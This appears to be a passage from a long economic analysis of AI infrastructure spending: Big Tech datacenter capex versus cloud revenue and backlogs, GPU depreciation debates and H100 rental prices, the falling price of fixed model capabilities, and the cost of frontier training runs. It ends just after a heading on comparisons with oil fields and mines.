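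Lenders' willingness to finance the chips is only limited evidence that they expect a good return. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults. Epoch AI concludes from such deals that institutional investors will lend against Anthropic's promised payments as long as an established supplier takes on part of the risk. Those investors are relying partly on Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips whether or not Anthropic earns enough from them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also count Anthropic's promised payments as future revenue in the order books that support their own datacenter spending.

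## The datacenter spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft spend far more on datacenters than Anthropic pays them in rent. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure (capex) of these three companies and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. For these companies, the input is capex and the easiest output to observe is cloud revenue, the money customers pay to use their computers.

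Cloud revenue at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rose 56 percent over the same year. At those rates, doubling capex would go with about 65 percent more cloud revenue, a less than proportional increase. But most of a quarter's capex buys equipment that starts generating revenue later, so comparing new revenue with the previous year's capex is fairer.

### The size of the buildout

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Growth in a year | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Capex planned for 2026 ($bn) |
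|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 114% | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 30% | 18.6 | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 84% | −26.0 | 720–740 |

The growth rate depends on what counts as capex. *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), a broker's note in 中金在线, puts cash payments alone at $200.5 billion, up 108 percent. Most of the difference comes from Microsoft, which acquired much more of its capacity a year earlier through finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

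Meta (2026) reports the same capex for itself as Fitzgerald does. Figures for Amazon range from $75.9 billion to $78.7 billion, probably because some leave out leases. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. On Fitzgerald's figures, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took $51.1 billion, or about 65 percent. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73 percent, which doesn't match.)

In January, the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, roughly $90 billion less than they plan now. Rijo (2026) points out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet still has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its planned range. Amazon has only about $40 billion of its planned $220 billion left to spend. Spending growth in any one quarter therefore partly reflects when the bills arrive.

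Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* reports that Alphabet forecast more than $300 billion, but Cai and Sriram of Reuters say that Alphabet's executives gave no number. They attribute the $300 billion figure only to an investor who feared spending would reach it. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

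The four companies can no longer pay for such increases out of free cash flow, which is cash from operations less capex. Their combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion the year before. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, and fell further in the third. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) attributes this partly to a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine and a growing stock of chips that Alphabet plans to sell. Without the fine, free cash flow would still have been about −$3.9 billion.

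Alphabet is in no danger of running out of money. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares in the quarter and ended it with $265 billion in cash and securities. But the four companies' operations generated $175.5 billion in the quarter, or about $700 billion a year, only 10 percent more than a year earlier. If that cash flow grows 10 percent again and capex reaches $1 trillion, the companies will need about $225 billion from other sources in 2027.

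### Cloud revenue and backlogs

A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has yet to earn.

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2025 ($bn) | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Growth | Backlog ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 33.0 | 46.0 | 39% | about 578 |
| Microsoft Azure | 22.4 | 33.2 | 48% | 677 |
| Google Cloud | 15.2 | 30.7 | 103% | 561 |
| Total | 70.6 | 109.9 | 56% | about 1,816 |

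Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* confirms Azure's growth and the $677 billion backlog, but that figure covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including office software. Combined revenue growth for the three has sped up from 48 percent in the second quarter, and AWS's growth has accelerated for six quarters in a row. AWS's backlog was only $200 billion a year earlier, according to Amazon (2025).

The contracts run for years, so only part of their total value will become revenue soon. Alphabet expects to recognize a little over 55 percent of its backlog as revenue within 24 months, or about $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $123 billion a year, so signed contracts alone would support a business about a quarter larger than today's.

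Microsoft's backlog hardly changed over the quarter. 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft's new commercial bookings were 12 percent lower than a year earlier, when an unusually large Azure order had raised the total.

### Extra revenue per dollar of capex

Google Cloud's revenue rose from $15.16 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.71 billion a year later. Multiplying the difference by four turns it into a yearly rate. The input is Alphabet's capex for 2025, which the company expected to be between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Quartz. Taking the middle of that range gives

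$$\frac{4 \times (30.71 - 15.16)}{92} = \frac{62.2}{92} \approx 0.68$$

Each dollar of capex was therefore followed by about 68 cents a year of extra cloud revenue. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's $1.25 of extra revenue per extra dollar of compute, because Anthropic has to pay for its compute again every quarter, while a server that Alphabet buys once can bring in revenue for several years.

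The same calculation is possible for more than one year at Amazon. Amazon (2025) reported operating cash flow of $130.7 billion and free cash flow of $14.8 billion for the year to September 2025, so its capex, less some sales and incentives, was $115.9 billion. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that this figure rose by $94.8 billion the following year. The last row of the table assumes that AWS grows by 40 percent, the minimum that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects for 2027.

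| Capex in the year to September | Amount ($bn) | Extra yearly AWS revenue a year later ($bn) | Revenue per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 65.0 | 22.2 | 0.34 |
| 2025 | 115.9 | 51.9 | 0.45 |
| 2026 | 210.7 | 73.6 (projected) | 0.35 |

Amazon's ratios are lower than Alphabet's partly because they include spending on warehouses. About 70 percent of Amazon's capex went to AWS in the third quarter of 2025, and counting only that share raises the ratio from 0.45 to about 0.64.

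Amazon's return per dollar rose after one near-doubling of capex and, on Jassy's projection, would fall back after the next. AWS would have to grow by about 51 percent to keep the return at 45 cents per dollar. Google Cloud would have to grow even faster, more than doubling again within a year, for Alphabet to earn another 68 cents on each dollar of the roughly $200 billion it is spending in 2026.

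### What the ratio leaves out

Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion over the same year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). That increase is worth about $30 billion a year, or 33 cents per dollar of 2025 capex. But the cloud division doesn't bear all the costs of the models it sells. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports a quarterly loss of $7.66 billion in "Alphabet-level activities", mainly from AI research and development. Charging part of that research to the cloud division would lower the return.

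Other omissions make the return look too low. Alphabet also uses its datacenters for search, YouTube, its Gemini app and training, which bring in no cloud revenue. Google's advertising revenue grew 11 percent, or about $8 billion, in the quarter, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that came from AI. Google's chief business officer also blamed slower growth in search advertising partly on people using AI Mode, a chatbot version of search that still carries few advertisements.

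Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, so a cloud ratio can't measure its return. Meta says AI already brings in substantial extra advertising revenue. By its own measurements, advertisers who followed its AI assistant's suggestions spent 9 percent more than similar advertisers who didn't, and got nearly 5 percent more sales or other responses at the same cost per response. Advertisers chose whether to follow the suggestions, so the assistant may not have caused all the difference. Meta expects its spending on new models to take longer to pay off.

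Hardware sales have the opposite effect. Alphabet has begun selling systems built around its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It counts the sales as cloud revenue but records the chips as inventory, not capex. If these sales had made up $3 billion of the quarter's revenue, for example, the ratio without them would be 0.55.

Some of what Alphabet bought in 2025 is not yet running, while some equipment bought in 2026 already is. Dividing instead by the $132 billion of capex in the first nine months of 2026 would give 0.47.

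Alphabet and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, whose minimum payments make up about a fifth of each company's backlog. If Alphabet invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Google Cloud, cloud revenue rises by $10 billion even though no outside customer has paid anything. Alphabet receives shares in return, but their value depends on what the developer can eventually earn. Gains on such stakes can exceed cloud profits. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income in the second quarter mainly from its investments in Anthropic, compared with $16.6 billion of operating income from AWS.

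Microsoft has a similar connection with OpenAI. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* says that Microsoft is reportedly entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and received $10 billion from this in the quarter. Both figures can be right only if OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion in those three months. In August, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, which would make Microsoft's share about $2 billion a quarter.

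### What the next datacenter costs

Part of the growth in capex comes from higher equipment prices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named more expensive memory and storage among the causes of faster capex growth in the first half of 2027. If equipment prices rose by 20 percent in a year, for instance, 84 percent more spending would buy only 53 percent more equipment.

Shortages also make capacity more expensive or delay it. Cai and Sriram report bottlenecks in the supply of advanced chips and of power for datacenters. Chips earn nothing while they wait for a power connection, and newer chips surpass them in the meantime. If a chip can earn revenue for five years, a six-month wait uses up a tenth of that time. Alphabet has turned to other companies' datacenters to fill the gap, and S&P Global (2026) expected the higher cost of doing so to reduce Alphabet's profit margins.

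Microsoft also relies on such suppliers. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* attributes its capex of $45.2 billion, instead of the planned $50 billion, to late deliveries from some of them in the third quarter. Investors welcomed the extra cash, and Microsoft's shares rose while Alphabet's fell, but Microsoft had only postponed the spending.

Better chips lower the cost of compute. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, so the price of a given amount of compute halves about every 2.3 years. If all capex went to chips and prices followed this trend, 84 percent more spending would buy about 2.5 times as much compute. A 20 percent rise in other equipment costs would offset only part of that gain.

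Experience and scale can also raise output without any new datacenter. During the quarter, Microsoft freed capacity on its existing processors and storage and sold it to customers. Meta expects to make Muse, its new AI product, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Alphabet and Amazon design their own chips, and the design cost per chip falls as they make more of them. The ratio of revenue to capex may therefore improve later even if the next datacenter earns no more than the last.

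### How long a training run can usefully last

Developers have also increased training compute by using the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It expects that extending runs beyond about nine months won't be worthwhile, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake a run in progress.

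Suppose that a developer wants a model ready by a fixed date. A run of length $L$ must start $L$ years before then, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate $g$, the effective compute of the run is

$$E \propto L\,e^{-gL}$$

The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks because a longer run must start earlier, with older technology. The derivative is zero when $gL = 1$, so the best length is $1/g$. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

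The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. It is about 12 months if efficiency doubles every year and under 5 months if efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter. Epoch AI expects the trend in run length to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Some developers are still well below the limit. Microsoft, for example, trained its latest base model in 38 days.

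After that, extra compute has to come from more or better chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, chips contribute a factor of about 3.6. A developer that reaches the limit must get the full fivefold increase from chips or accept slower growth. If gains are log-linear in compute, slower growth would reduce yearly gains by about a fifth, or by more if longer runs account for a third of scaling, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2018. Developers could ease the limit by adding chips partway through a run or spreading the run over several sites, but both require more chips.

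### Contracted demand or rivalry

The companies present the buildout as a response to demand they can't yet meet. Hood says customers still want more than Microsoft can supply, and the backlogs show that many have signed contracts for years ahead. Profits support this account so far. AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, faster than its revenue. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* says Amazon's backlog comes from a wide mix of customers, not just a few AI developers, although Anthropic alone makes up a fifth of it.

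But the companies have promised to buy more than their customers have contracted to buy from them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, nearly twice Google Cloud's backlog, with some running past 2031. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Alphabet will use some of what it buys for search and advertising and resell some as TPU systems. Still, a good part of the spending depends on sales that Alphabet hasn't yet made.

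Companies might also build this much because each would lose business to its rivals if it built less. Suppose two companies can each build $100 billion or $200 billion of datacenters, and they divide customers' spending in proportion to capacity. The table shows revenue and profit over the datacenters' whole life, excluding running costs.

| A builds ($bn) | B builds ($bn) | Total revenue ($bn) | A's profit ($bn) | B's profit ($bn) |
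|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 400 | 67 | 33 |
| 200 | 200 | 480 | 40 | 40 |

Company A makes more profit by building $200 billion of datacenters than by building $100 billion, whatever company B does, and the same is true of B. But when both build $200 billion, each makes a profit of $40 billion, instead of the $50 billion it would make if both built $100 billion. Together they spend another $200 billion and bring in $180 billion more revenue. Neither has made a mistake, because part of the extra revenue each company gets from building more is taken from the other.

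Meta, which is creating a new class of shares, cites the scale of investment "required to compete" as a reason for raising money. Reuters reports that investors worry both that the companies are overspending and that any company that holds back will fall behind. Jassy says that it might be more convenient to spread Amazon's spending over 25 years, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity by doing so. That is consistent with spending either to meet demand or to keep up with rivals, since customers who can't get capacity from Amazon may give up on a project or go to Google.

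Alphabet's 68 cents may include some revenue of this kind. Google Cloud's share of the three companies' cloud revenue rose from 21 to 28 percent in a year. If its share of the same total had stayed at 21 percent, it would have earned $23.6 billion in the third quarter, and the 68 cents would have been 37. But some of the gain in share came from TPU sales, and growth at AWS and Azure also sped up, so Google Cloud was not simply taking their customers.

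Prices would be better evidence of whether the companies have overbuilt than full datacenters are, because rivals can fill their datacenters at prices too low to repay the cost of building them. If the price of renting a given chip falls faster than the cost of supplying it, the companies have probably built too much. Hood said that prices for high-quality models were higher than Microsoft expected, which counts against overbuilding for now. Overbuilding would also be easier to judge if each company published its backlog excluding orders from customers it has invested in, and its profit on datacenters that have been running for several years.

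Microsoft's late deliveries could provide a small test of whether customers are waiting for capacity, because suppliers delayed it for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft expects much of the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027. If Azure then grows faster without price cuts, customers were probably waiting. But if AWS and Google Cloud slow down at the same time, Azure is more likely to be taking business from them.

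## How fast chips and models lose their value

At 68 cents of extra cloud revenue a year, a dollar of Alphabet's capex would pay for itself in about 18 months, before running costs. That assumes the chips keep bringing in that revenue. Some chips break down, and others earn less because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. A trained model doesn't wear out, but it can lose most of its value within months if rivals offer something as good for less.

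Company accounts record these losses only roughly. A chip's owner spreads its cost over a number of years, called the chip's useful life. The actual loss of earning power, called economic depreciation, can be much faster or slower.

### Six years or three

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips. If it spreads the cost evenly over six years, it records an expense of $16.7 billion a year. If it uses three years instead, the expense is $33.3 billion a year. The six-year schedule adds $16.7 billion to profit in each of the first three years and subtracts the same amount in each of the next three. The total cost and the cash paid are the same either way.

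The choice of useful life matters more when spending grows quickly. If a company doubles its purchases every year, its annual depreciation expense equals about 33 percent of that year's spending with a six-year life and 58 percent with a three-year life. Equipment that isn't yet in service adds nothing to the expense. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) puts the large cloud companies' unfinished assets at more than $100 billion.

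At the start of 2020, Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over three years. By 2023, both spread it over six. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its period from five years to five and a half.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that these lives were far too long because companies would replace the hardware every two to three years. He estimated that the major cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, roughly what cutting the assumed life of $350 billion of chips from six years to three would add to annual depreciation. The possible understatement has since grown. If half of the four companies' planned capex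 for 2026 goes on chips and servers, a three-year life would add about $61 billion a year to depreciation on that year's purchases alone.

Burry called the practice fraud, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Under American accounting rules, however, a longer useful life is a change of estimate, which a company may make if it has evidence that the assets will last that long. Burry's fund had reported holding options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell.

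Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they have seen the chips stay in use that long. Nvidia has a financial interest in the question too, since chips look cheaper to buyers who expect them to last, and cloud companies report higher profits when they assume longer lives.

*On GPU Depreciation*, another reply, from the chip-price tracking company Ornn, argues that chips lose value mostly because new designs come out, not because they break down. Microsoft's cloud retired four older types of Nvidia chip seven to nine years after their launch. But a chip can stay in service for years while earning very little. Ornn sells protection against falling chip prices, so it benefits if owners believe that accounting schedules can't predict the declines.

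The limited evidence on breakdowns fits Ornn's view. While training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days caused by faults in the chips or their memory. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, only about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate.

H100 systems have sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, according to National Law Review. Straight-line depreciation over six years leaves half the cost on the books after three years, while a three-year schedule leaves nothing. Resale prices are therefore probably closer to the six-year schedule, though a chip that loses most of its value early would justify larger depreciation charges in the first years.

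### When a chip repays its price

In an invented example, a chip costs $30,000 and earns $12,000 after running costs in its first year. The table compares earnings that fall 30 percent a year with earnings that fall 10 percent.

| Year | Earnings, falling 30% | Total so far | Earnings, falling 10% | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $8,400 | $20,400 | $10,800 | $22,800 |
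| 3 | $5,880 | $26,280 | $9,720 | $32,520 |
| 4 | $4,116 | $30,396 | $8,748 | $41,268 |
| 5 | $2,881 | $33,277 | $7,873 | $49,141 |

The chip recovers its price only near the end of the fourth year with the faster decline. With the slower decline, it recovers its price in the third year and earns about $49,000 over five years.

Interest makes the difference larger. If the first year's earnings are $E$, the yearly decline is $d$ and the interest rate is $r$, then the present value of everything the chip will ever earn is

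$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E(1-d)^{t-1}}{(1+r)^t} = \frac{E}{r+d}$$

At 10 percent interest and with earnings that decline by 30 percent a year, $V$ is $12,000 divided by 0.4, or $30,000. The chip would break even only if it ran forever. Its earnings over five years are worth about $26,900 today, compared with $38,000 if they decline by 10 percent a year.

Earnings also fall faster than rents, because the chip uses as much power as before. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 60 cents an hour to run, a 30 percent cut in rent reduces its earnings from $1.40 to 80 cents, or by 43 percent.

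Burry's concern is reasonable given how fast new chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If the rent on an old chip matched the cost of the same performance from a new one, the rent would fall by about 33 percent a year. At that rate, the owner in the example would lose money after interest.

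### What H100 chips have rented for

The H100 is a good test of this prediction because Nvidia launched it in 2022 and has since released much better chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has tracked the rent on one-year H100 contracts since 2023. It surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and reports the middle half of the prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also describes a second index, which combines the survey with posted prices from many cloud providers.

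| Period | One-year contract ($ per chip-hour) | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the contract rent fell by about 24 percent a year, fairly close to the decline expected from better chips alone. Burry made his argument a month later. By April 2026, the rent had risen 41 percent, from $1.70 to $2.40 an hour, which reduced its average decline since late 2023 to about 8 percent a year. The increase raises the annual revenue from a chip that is rented out all year from about $14,900 to $21,000, and nearly all of the difference is profit for the owner.

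Many people had expected H100 rents to drop sharply once Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, became widely available, but rents rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and openly available models. Memory also became several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new datacenters, which kept supply tight. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market.

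The composite index hardly moved while contract rents rose, probably because providers seldom change their posted prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise those prices. On-demand H100s had sold out by February.

Nearly all figures for the rest of 2026 show rents rising, but they differ on how much. World Journal cites Silicon Data figures showing that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data to show how rents had changed since January. The H100's rent rose 35 percent according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, but 54 percent according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The 35 percent is more likely to be the actual rise, because the 54 percent belongs to a set of figures, from 9 to 143 percent, that Asianet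 Newsable describes as the gap between actual rents and a six-year straight-line decline. Andreessen Horowitz also has a financial interest in the source of the data, since a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announced an investment in the company.

Actual and advertised H100 rental prices differ as well. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an advertised price from one month with a completed rental from another could therefore produce a false trend.

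In November, Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Twice the price is the best case, and Nvidia has an obvious reason to mention it. But owners seem to expect several more years of earnings. In October, a Chinese provider offered H100 servers on a five-year lease at about 14.6 yuan per chip-hour, or a little over $2. This was an asking price, and Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* says the contract was not yet final.

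Three years was too short an estimate of the H100's life. Some of these chips have been in use for well over three years, and they rent for about as much as they did on one-year contracts in 2023. However, their owners benefited from a shortage that neither Burry nor his critics predicted, and it may not last long enough to help those who buy chips in 2026.

Rental prices for newer chips showed some signs of falling late in the year. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent in November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, said prices were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and were rising for large, well-connected clusters.

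SpaceX cut its price for smaller customers renting Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, also reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. The price cut may not indicate a weak market, because SpaceX had been charging far more than the going rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Blackwell rents at $9.52 to $10.85 at the end of November. Losing a tenant for 50,000 chips is a more serious sign, and the next tenant's rent would be good evidence of what the chips are still worth.

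### The falling price of a fixed capability

Models lose their value much faster than chips. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any available model could reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times. It fell by 50 to 52 percent a quarter for mathematics problems and by 39 to 43 percent for game puzzles.

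The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 66 percent a quarter. After two years, the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cites a test of graduate-level science on which OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question. About a year and a half later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 750-fold reduction. Tom's Hardware suggests that the slower rate may be a sign of slowing progress. But the slowdown depends on how old a level of performance is, so it would appear even if each new level became cheaper as quickly as the last.

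Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a capability level can charge extra until others catch up. If so, part of the price drop is lost profit, not lower cost. Tadepalli cites a breakdown in which better hardware cuts the price of achieving a fixed score by about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms cut it by about threefold. Together they account for roughly a fourfold drop, leaving about another threefold to explain. Competition probably explains some of the remainder. Developers also use extra compute to train small models, which are then cheaper to run.

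Some of the price drop may not be real, because developers can train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Prices fell more slowly on tests with random elements, which are harder to prepare for.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a much slower decline, about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. It measures the list price per token across models of different quality, while Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of a whole answer from the cheapest model that is good enough. When a model needs fewer tokens, only the cost of an answer falls. That cost matters more to a developer worried about losing customers to a cheaper rival.

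A developer's own products can also make its best model less valuable. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna 11 weeks after its flagship GPT-5.5, at a fifth of the price per token. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna beat GPT-5.5 on nine of 23 benchmarks. Luna was far worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3 percent to GPT-5.5's 81.5 percent, so customers who needed that had a good reason to keep paying for GPT-5.5. Terra, another model launched with Luna, gave customers no such reason to choose it, because at every setting Luna or the larger GPT-5.6 Sol was either better at no extra cost or as good and cheaper.

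Falling prices for a fixed capability help explain why chips and models lose value so differently. Suppose an owner used a chip to provide the same capability for a year while algorithms improved threefold. The chip would produce about three times as many answers, but each would sell for a thirteenth of the earlier price, so the chip's revenue would fall by about three-quarters. Owners avoid this by running newer models, for which customers pay more. Each better model therefore benefits the old chips that can run it, but competes with old models.

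### How followers catch up

Leading models do not stay ahead for long. American and Chinese models have traded the top position several times since early 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Anyone can download and run an open model, which limits what companies can charge for other models of the same quality. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

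Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's "meek models" argument gives a reason to expect this gap to shrink. In their setup, as MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) explains, two developers start with $1,000 each for training. One multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year, and the other never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and chip performance every two years, so that a dollar buys four times as much effective compute each year. The follower's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the leader's 14.4-fold. If $a$ is the exponent for reducible loss, the gap between them after $t$ years, as a share of the loss they started with, is

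$$G(t) = 4^{-at} - 14.4^{-at}$$

With the 2022 scaling law's published exponent of 0.154, the gap peaks at about 24 percent after 3.3 years. It then falls to 10 percent after 10 years, even though the leader is by then spending several hundred thousand times as much. The gap narrows because the follower's loss keeps falling while the leader has little left to remove.

The result depends on the follower getting every improvement immediately, and a leader can slow the follower by keeping its methods secret. If a dollar bought no more effective compute over time, the first term would stay at 1 and the gap would only widen. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their model applies when developers train on synthetic data, from which models might learn skills that people don't have. They add that in competitive settings such as games, a small difference in performance can matter a great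 deal.

The size of the leader's advantage also depends on which output is measured. The gap in loss shrinks, but the gap in task length may not. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a follower that is always a year behind can complete tasks only an eighth as long as the leader can. Customers with long tasks would still pay for the leading model, while customers with short ones might not notice a difference.

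### The time left to recover a training run

New capabilities are getting more expensive to develop, even as the cost of any fixed capability falls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says this estimate covers the energy and hardware used in the final run, with the hardware's cost spread over its life, but leaves out researchers' pay and experiments. At that growth rate, a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

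Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year, but only since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If training costs have followed their longer-term trend since then, and the whole gain is attributed to the final training run, the index rose by nearly 8 points for each doubling of training cost. On those assumptions, each extra dollar bought less than a third as much progress as it had a year before.

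The developer must recover this growing cost before the model loses its value. If a model's earnings, net of running costs, fall by a fraction $f$ each quarter, its lifetime earnings equal its first-quarter earnings divided by $f$. The table applies this formula to a $1 billion run and its successor a year later, using Emberson and Roodman's rates.

| Fall in earnings per quarter | Lifetime earnings, in multiples of the first quarter | First quarter needed to recover $1 billion | First quarter needed to recover $3.5 billion |
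|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.5 | $660 million | $2.3 billion |
| 47% | 2.1 | $470 million | $1.6 billion |
| 32% | 3.1 | $320 million | $1.1 billion |

At the middle rate of decline, a model makes nearly half of its lifetime earnings in the first three months, so a delayed launch or an early rival would greatly reduce them. By the end of a year, the earnings rate has fallen by 92 percent, which leaves little of the year of sales that Amodei assumes in his example of profitable models.

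Growing use can offset this. If customers use the model 50 percent more each quarter, its earnings fall by only about 20 percent a quarter, and over its life it earns nearly five times what it earned in its first quarter. If use grows by 89 percent a quarter, earnings stay level. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped by nearly 60 percent since May and that this had increased use.

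Developers also don't cut the price of an existing model every time a cheaper one appears. *The Price of Intelligence* found that list prices for the same model fell by only about 7 percent a year. Instead, the developer loses revenue as customers leave, but many of them stay for a while. Tom's Hardware points out that a company that switches has to test the new model, adapt its software and decide whether it trusts the supplier. Customers may also move to the same developer's next model, in which case the old model loses revenue but the developer keeps it.

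The faster rivals can catch up, the more a leading developer has to earn each quarter to recover the extra cost of being first. If efficiency triples and chip performance per dollar grows by 49 percent in a year, a follower that waits 12 months can match a $1 billion run for about $220 million. The leader then has four quarters to earn the other $780 million from its lead, or about $195 million a quarter. If the follower waits only six months, it pays about $470 million. The leader's extra cost drops to $530 million, but it has just two quarters to recover it, at $265 million each.

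## Comparisons with oil fields and mines

A developer whose model earns less every quarter resembles an oil company with an ageing field. Both also tend to pay more for each additional unit of output. Ilya Sutskever has compared training data to fossil fuel, and economists have studied such resources for two centuries. They usually measure output as a physical quantity, such as tonnes of copper, and define the return as output per unit of labor, money or energy.

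### Working the best deposits first

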